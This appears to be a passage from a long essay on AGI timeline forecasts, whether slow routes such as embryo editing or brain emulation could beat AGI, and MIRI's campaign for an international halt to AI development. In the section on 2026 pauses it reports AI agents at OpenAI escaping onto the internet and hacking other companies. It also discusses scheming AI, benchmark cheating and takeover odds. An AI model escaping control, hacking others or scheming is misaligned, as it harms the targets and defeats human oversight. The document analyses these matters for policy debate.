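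In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was somewhat less likely than not. He agreed that timelines had shortened, but worried that some people were overreacting.

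### Are the trends a good guide?

There are good reasons to be cautious about the November forecasts. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period used for comparison. Both could make the acceleration look larger than it is. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry, acknowledged that their modelling might contain errors, and could not firmly explain why their earlier model had failed. On the other hand, METR found no major bottleneck that would slow progress in the next twelve months, though it was not confident of this.

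Earlier forecasts relied heavily on METR's time horizons, which had been doubling about every four months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The treatment of cheating can change a horizon even more, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

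Even a steady doubling time would not show that difficulty rises steadily with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. No one knows what horizon would be enough to automate a programmer, and the AI Futures Project suspects that any finite horizon might be too short.

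METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If AGI requires this kind of judgement, it may be further away than the benchmarks suggest. A delay for this reason would not help Leike's plan, because the same weakness would limit AI as an alignment researcher.

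Ramez Naam, a technology writer, made a related objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compared the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Between June and October, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* predicted. This is the best evidence against the shortest forecasts, because it comes from ordinary work instead of benchmarks. But Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

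### How often would a slow route finish first?

Suppose that each year has the same chance of producing AGI, provided nobody has built it yet. If the median wait is *m* years, a route that takes *T* years finishes before AGI with probability

P = 2^(−T/m)

If the median time to AGI is 9 years, as in MIRI's poll, the chance of AGI is about 7.4% a year, and a 25-year route has about a 15% chance of finishing before AGI arrives (2^(−25/9)). If the median is 24 years, or around 2050, the yearly chance of AGI is 2.8%, and the route has about a 49% chance of finishing first. The table also includes a median of 2 years, which is somewhat longer than the AI Futures team now expects.

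| Route | Rough lead time from late 2026 | Finishes first if AGI's median is 2 years away | 9 years away | 24 years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that does alignment research | Starts shortly before AGI, whenever that is | – | – | – |
| Interpretability able to certify an AGI | Nobody knows | – | – | – |
| Adult gene editing | 10 years, as a guess, if it works at all | 3% | 46% | 75% |
| Embryo selection | 25 years | 0.02% | 15% | 49% |
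| Embryo editing or repeated selection | 35 years, if the methods take another 10 | Under 0.01% | 7% | 36% |
| Emulation of a human brain | 50 years, from past trends in mapping costs | Under 0.01% | 2% | 24% |
| Foundations research at its past pace | 100 years | Under 0.01% | 0.05% | 6% |

Even these figures overstate the enhancement methods' chances, because they count a method as finished once the enhanced people can start work. If those people then needed ten years to solve alignment, the chance for embryo editing would fall from 7% to 3% with a 9-year median for AGI's arrival, and from 36% to 27% with a 24-year median. Embryo selection is available now, but its gains are small.

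By the same formula, Soares's old forecast of an 85% chance of AGI between 2021 and 2070 implies a median wait of about 18 years, if the yearly chance is constant. A 25-year programme begun in 2021 would then have had a 38% chance of finishing before AGI arrived. Those odds fit his remark that he doubted there was time for superbabies, but they are far from hopeless. Anyone who shares the AI Futures team's view would now be much more pessimistic than he was.

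### Three people with the same median

A constant yearly chance of AGI is an assumption made for convenience. It implies that someone who in 2023 expected AGI to be nine years away should still have expected it to be nine years away in 2026, but many forecasters have shortened their estimates as AI improved.

Suppose three people all give a median of nine years until AGI. The first is 80% sure that it will take between 5 and 17 years. The second assumes a constant yearly chance of AGI, so her 80% range is 1.4 to 30 years. The third has an 80% range of 1.3 to 62 years. If the first and third beliefs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the three people give a 25-year route a 2%, 15% and 25% chance, respectively, of finishing before AGI arrives. With a median of 24 years and the same relative uncertainty, all three would give it between 47% and 49%. The shape of the distribution therefore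 matters most when a route takes much longer than the median wait for AGI.

The AI Futures Project expects growth in computing power and in the number of researchers to slow in later years, which would spread out the remaining probability and is a reason to expect a long tail. In August, Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. If the yearly chance stayed constant, 60% by the first date would imply about 90% by the second. He kept his figure lower mostly because his model might have left something out.

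Doubt about the model can matter more than the model's own forecast. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that the short forecasts are roughly right, with a median of 2 years until AGI, and a 20% chance that they miss something important and the median is 24 years. Her overall median is still under 3 years, but she should give a 25-year route almost a 10% chance of finishing before AGI arrives. Nearly all of that chance comes from the possibility that the short forecasts are wrong. Someone with the same overall median who assumed a constant yearly chance of AGI would give the route less than 0.2%.

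These calculations also assume that a route's lead time doesn't depend on how fast AI improves. But better AI can shorten the lead time for emulation by tracing neurons and fitting models of cells more quickly, though it doesn't shorten the time a child takes to grow up.

### Betting on a late arrival

A plan may be worth pursuing even if it has only a small chance of finishing in time. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a rapid advance in 2027 would allow, but also bad if it depends on everything happening in 2027 and has no fallback. GeneSmith and kman expect AI to take over before the first heavily edited children grow up, but they work on embryo editing partly because they could be wrong.

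Soares's own numbers provide some support for slow routes. If most of the chance of survival lies in futures where AGI comes late, work that helps only in those futures deserves more weight than their probability alone suggests. But he also thought the odds of survival would be much better in those futures anyway, because everyone else would have longer to work on alignment too. So a slow route is valuable there only if it solves something that the extra decades of ordinary research would not.

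Waiting for better forecasts makes a long programme less likely to finish before AGI arrives. With a 9-year median and a constant yearly chance of AGI, a 25-year programme that starts today has a 15% chance of finishing first. If its funders wait five years to see how AI develops, the chance falls to 10%. If they start now and AGI arrives in three years, they lose only three years of spending, and the early steps, such as the first monkey experiments for embryo editing, are fairly cheap.

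Someone who is nearly certain of short timelines should prefer to spend the money on work that might help within two years. For most other people, the conflict between that and the slower work is smaller than it looks, because most of the geneticists and neuroscientists who would do the slower work could not improve the alignment of next year's models.

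## Would a halt to AI development make the human routes workable?

Even if AGI is likely to arrive before anyone finishes a brain emulation or raises an enhanced child, governments could try to delay it. MIRI now wants a halt, an enforced international stop to developing more capable AI. A halt lasting decades would remove the main objection to the human routes. The pauses companies made in 2026 lasted weeks, and the US government rejected even a slowdown.

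### What the delay would be for

MIRI's leaders did not always want a halt. In Yudkowsky's September 2021 discussion, a participant asked him whether it was hopeless to stir up so much public fear that all AGI projects became difficult. He replied that this might delay AGI by three months or two years, and asked, "What's that delay for, if we all die at the end?" He also thought public fear was hard to direct. Officials might decide that their own country had to build AGI first, and the public might block the one project that could use a breakthrough in alignment. The participant pointed out that public opposition had delayed human genetic engineering by more than three months. Yudkowsky answered that it had also blocked the good uses and driven the science abroad.

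By January 2024, MIRI had made an international halt its first priority. MIRI said it had changed its mind because its leaders had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public had taken the danger more seriously than they expected. An essay by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide moratorium was the most visited page on *TIME* magazine's website for a week. When Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI, he asked the guests how likely they thought doomsday was. MIRI still considered its policy work very unlikely to save the world, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of.

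MIRI wanted the halt to last until people understood AI far better and could keep dangerous systems away from reckless or malicious groups. If governments would not agree to that, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a project or the whole field later.

Yudkowsky and Soares now also had an answer to the question from 2021. The delay would give people time to enhance their own minds, and the enhanced people would work on alignment. MIRI did not plan to enhance anyone itself. When a reader asked whether it would help to explore neglected approaches to cognitive enhancement, someone speaking for MIRI replied that it would probably make more sense to encourage others to do so.

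A reader of MIRI's update on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether it would be better to speed up enhancement than to push for a halt. By the last section's arithmetic, if AGI has a constant yearly chance of arriving and a median wait of nine years, cutting a 25-year enhancement route to 15 years raises its chance of finishing before AGI arrives from 15% to 31%. If the median wait is two years, the same cut raises the chance from 0.02% to 0.6%. Speeding up enhancement is therefore useful if AGI is fairly far away, but it can't replace a halt if AGI is close.

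### Could regulators recognise success?

Soares's second reason for preferring the human routes was that regulators would struggle to tell when it was safe to lift a halt. MIRI would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never built a superintelligence, so it wants them to lift the halt eventually. But even specialists can't agree on whether a given piece of alignment theory is progress, as the disputes over automated research showed.

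Soares thought the criteria for success would be much clearer for emulation or cognitive enhancement. He also thought these could bring many of the near-term benefits of an aligned AGI, including help reducing other threats to human survival.

He is right about the early stages. A regulator can check whether edited children are healthy, or whether an emulation remembers what the original person knew. A failed project may harm the people involved terribly, but it won't kill everyone. The criteria get less clear as the projects near their goal. No existing test can measure an IQ of 200, and an emulation could pass every test its makers thought of and still have damaged values.

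Under Soares's proposal, regulators would face a difficult judgement at the end of the halt. If the enhanced researchers announced that they had solved alignment and that it was safe to build a superintelligence, the regulators still couldn't check the proof, so they would have to decide whether to trust the people who wrote it. That is easier than trusting an AI that might be scheming, especially if several independent groups of enhanced people agree.

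### What MIRI asks governments to do

MIRI's position hardened over the next two years. In an end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended frontier AI research. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI wrote that its staff would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. Anyone who expects such AI within two decades should also expect a child conceived now to grow up too late to help, unless AI development halts.

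In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argued that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone will die, and they called for a worldwide shutdown. MIRI's technical governance team then drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes to stop dangerous advances in AI capabilities while letting people keep the safe applications they already have. The agreement would last until AI development could continue without the risks of extinction, misuse and conflict between states.

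Soares described how such an agreement might work in an interview for Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026). Training a frontier AI takes tens or hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, so the United States and China could treat the chips like nuclear weapons material, with known locations and international monitoring. He thought an agreement between the two would be enough to stop any company or third country from going ahead alone. In October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings*, he again asked governments to stop training general-purpose AI and to favour specialised uses such as cancer research and safer self-driving cars. He put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 50%.

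MIRI summarizes its position in 2026 as that people should stop all AI development until somebody has solved the alignment problem. This leaves open who would solve it and how long that would take. In November, MIRI took this message to the general public with an advertising campaign against superintelligence. One critic, in *rcc's Shortform* (2026), complained that the campaign's film shows what people would lose but never explains what superintelligence is or why it would kill anyone.

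### What a halt would change for each route

A halt would remove the objection about timing to human enhancement, but most of the other objections would remain. Geneticists would still have to find out whether genetic scores fitted to ordinary people predict anything far above the normal range. The children would still not have consented, and they might not want to work on alignment. A halt would also reduce the worry that an enhanced person might build AGI, because the chips would be much harder to get.

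A halt would give emulation researchers just as much extra time, and they could keep using the AI tools that trace neurons if the agreement allowed specialised systems. But it would revive the worry that brain research might produce a brain-like AI with nobody's values, because a developer trying to get around a ban on training larger networks would have a strong reason to study the brain.

Emulations would also be hard to allow while controlling chips. At the memory estimates given earlier, one emulated person would fill roughly 4,500 to 9,000 modern AI chips, and a hundred would fill 450,000 to 900,000. By Soares's account, that is more than enough to train a frontier AI. Inspectors would have to let an emulation project own this hardware and make sure it ran only emulated people. In the debate under MIRI's update, one reader argued that an emulation with thousands of years of experience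 and an altered brain would itself be a dangerous superintelligence, so regulators might want to limit what it could do as well.

Some readers thought nobody should work on emulation, even with unlimited time. One objected that the server's owner would have absolute power over the person running on it. The owner could run a copy so fast that she suffered for years in a minute, and nobody outside would know. This reader much preferred biological enhancement, which gives no one that kind of power over the people it produces.

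A halt would help automated alignment research in a different way, by making developers wait for alignment to catch up. It would then matter much less that the same AI can speed up capabilities research. People could spend years using models like those of 2026 to reduce every failure they knew how to measure. But Leike's plan needs each generation of AI to be somewhat more capable than the last, and a halt would forbid most of those steps. A halt also wouldn't make people better at recognising good theory, except by giving them time to practise.

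A halt would let interpretability researchers study one generation of models for decades, instead of starting again on a new one every few months. This might produce the deep understanding of minds that Soares wanted. But the researchers could not test their tools on an AI that had gone through the sharp left turn, since the purpose of the halt would be to prevent anyone from building one.

### How long would it have to hold?

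How much a halt helps the human routes depends heavily on how long it lasts. Suppose enhanced people need ten years to solve alignment once they can start work, while emulated researchers are fast enough to do it in one. The table uses the rough lead times from the last section to show the chance that a halt lasts long enough, assuming its chance of collapsing is the same each year.

| Route | Years of halt needed | Lasts long enough if the yearly chance of collapse is 1% | 3% | 10% |
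|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult gene editing, if it works | 20 | 82% | 54% | 12% |
| Embryo selection | 35 | 70% | 34% | 2.5% |
| Embryo editing or repeated selection | 45 | 64% | 25% | 0.9% |
| Emulation of a human brain | 51 | 60% | 21% | 0.5% |

These figures are slightly pessimistic, because a halt that collapsed would still have delayed AGI by some years, and developers might then need several more to build it. But they treat a halt as equally likely to collapse in every year, which is probably too optimistic about the later years. If training a dangerous AI takes 100,000 chips today and progress in algorithms and hardware halves this number every three years, it will take about 300 chips after 25 years and a single chip after 50. Inspectors can find a building with 100,000 chips but not every computer. A halt that lasts for decades would therefore have to restrict research into better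 algorithms and chips as well as large training runs.

The comparison with nuclear material gives some hope, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, which shows that an arms control agreement can last as long as emulation might take. But India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested nuclear weapons since then. The world has survived this spread of nuclear weapons, but Yudkowsky thinks it would not survive even one unaligned superintelligence.

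Someone would also have to deal with countries that refused to join. Yudkowsky has said that states should be willing to carry out military strikes on rogue data centres. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* lists this call among the reasons he is so controversial. In 2021 he had doubted that major governments could stop other developers unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. A treaty between the United States and China would make threats of force more credible, and less necessary against most other countries.

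### Would ordinary researchers be enough?

If ordinary people can solve alignment reasonably fast, the halt could be much shorter and nobody would have to be enhanced. If researchers solve it within ten years, as one reader thought they might, the halt would need to last no longer than that. That reader also worried that MIRI's turn to policy would draw people away from original work, and wanted more people to try ideas that did not rely on MIRI's assumptions.

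Another participant, who had argued with MIRI about this since 2011, thought it had once been overconfident that it could solve alignment quickly and was now overconfident that nobody could. This critic still favoured something like a pause. They gave a 50% chance that humanity would lose most of its potential because alignment failed, and a 50% chance that it would do so for another reason even if alignment succeeded, for a total of 75%. So someone can want a halt without sharing MIRI's view of alignment, though a person who mostly fears what people will do with obedient AI would want to use the time differently.

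MIRI's support for a halt depends on its view of alignment. Someone speaking for MIRI told a critic that if AI were easy to use for tasks such as building nanotechnology, the priority would be to use it to stop everyone else from destroying the world. This is the pivotal act that MIRI planned for in 2017. MIRI turned to governments after it stopped expecting to have an AI that could carry it out.

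Lisa Thiergart's dissent in the same update was more practical. She expected more from persuading AI companies' decision-makers and building a scientific consensus than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. She also thought nobody knew which measurements regulators should use, and that MIRI should spend at least a year or two helping to find out. Events have mostly supported her forecast about regulation. A halt would also need these measurements, because inspectors would have to know which systems to forbid. MIRI has since done more of this work, and its *Announcing* (2026) lists six new papers from its technical governance team.

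Someone else warned that MIRI would lose credibility if alignment appeared to make progress in the next few years, whether or not the progress was real. Such progress has begun to appear. AI agents can now reduce many known kinds of misbehaviour in small models, which a politician could easily take to mean that the problem is nearly solved. MIRI can answer that none of this was the hard part, but that argument is difficult to explain to a non-specialist.

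### Pauses in 2026

MIRI's audience grew much larger in the summer of 2026. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* how AI agents at OpenAI escaped onto the internet and, in July, began hacking other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone. Mowshowitz relates in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that Soares then went to Washington to meet one member of Congress, and about six came in with questions such as how much time was left.

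The companies did slow down, but briefly. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training again after further incidents and told the Associated Press that it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. A company can fix its security in that time, but a halt would have to last about 650 times as long as the two-week pause just for an enhanced child to reach the age of 25.

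The same month, Dario Amodei called on the industry to pace its development of AI, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, according to the reference list for Shapira's interview *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* These people know the technology well, and many of them would lose money if its development slowed. But a company that paces its development still intends to build a superintelligence, only more slowly.

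Slowing AI development would give researchers more time to test each new system and governments more time to prepare. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, therefore went too far when he argued in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that pacing would do nothing about the threat of extinction. His claim is nearly true of the human routes, though, because a delay of a year or two would hardly help them. An outright ban has some support. A British MP, Alex Sobel, introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence in September, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced similar legislation in the United States.

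The US government was not interested. The day after Amodei's appeal, a journalist asked Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down, according to *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, a hostile commentary in Common Dreams. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that "Whoever wins AI wins". Yudkowsky had feared a similar reaction in 2021, though rivalry with China seems to have motivated Trump more than fear of AI.

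Even so, the two governments agreed in September to a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A MIRI memo collects statements to show that China has been willing to discuss the global governance of AI since at least 2017. A treaty requires willingness to talk, but neither country has agreed to limit its AI training.

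American voters are more favourable to a halt than their government is. In a poll that Mowshowitz cites, nearly eight in ten want to slow or stop AI development, but that figure includes people who would accept slower development as well as those who want a halt. In other figures he quotes, AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues by importance to voters, even after rising as much in one week as in the whole previous year.

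### Can anyone get a halt, and could trying do harm?

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, whose company Gladstone AI wrote a risk assessment for the US government, don't expect a treaty. In Shapira's interview *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris says that the Senate would have to ratify it and that nobody has the technology to verify with confidence that China has stopped. The brothers expect Trump and Xi Jinping to make a direct deal after an AI disaster with a large death toll, such as a power cut that affects 93 million people for a month and kills two million. They want the United States to have a way to enforce the deal ready by then.

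Soares also thinks governments can reach agreements quickly in a crisis. Such a deal might work better for an emergency pause than for the human routes, because it would depend on two leaders and the memory of one event, and a 25-year halt would have to last through six American presidential elections.

Some people who want a pause have stopped planning on that timescale. Nikola Jurkovic, in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026), argues that if the leading company doesn't solve alignment in time, avoiding catastrophe will in many cases require a pause or very aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months. He recommends pressing the companies directly or lobbying California, and lobbying the federal government only after an incident roughly ten times as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. Neither a company nor a US state can stop AI development in China, so success would gain time mainly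 for technical work and a wider agreement.

Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky about much in 2022, but he now also wants to slow down. In the lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks they should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to brake later, when it matters most. Even a short slowdown could help the human routes if governments used it to learn how to monitor chips, because that would make a long halt easier to enforce.

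The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause and hopes it would last for decades, leaving time for alignment or human intelligence amplification. But in *Against SURA* (2026) he objects to demands that careful companies stop alone while others continue. If no global pause comes, he wants the careful companies to stay ahead and then spend their whole lead, perhaps two or six months, on alignment research with AI that is almost superintelligent. A company that has already stopped can't do this. He considers the plan dangerous but hard to improve on without a global pause.

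Mowshowitz replied in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He also thinks public resignations plainly work, and the response to Coxon's resignation supports him. His disagreement with Alexander depends partly on how much a few months of alignment research could achieve. Yudkowsky didn't expect even two years to be enough, and if he is right, a careful company gives up very little by stopping. If Christiano was right in 2022 that AI systems can help substantially with alignment, the company may give up a good deal.
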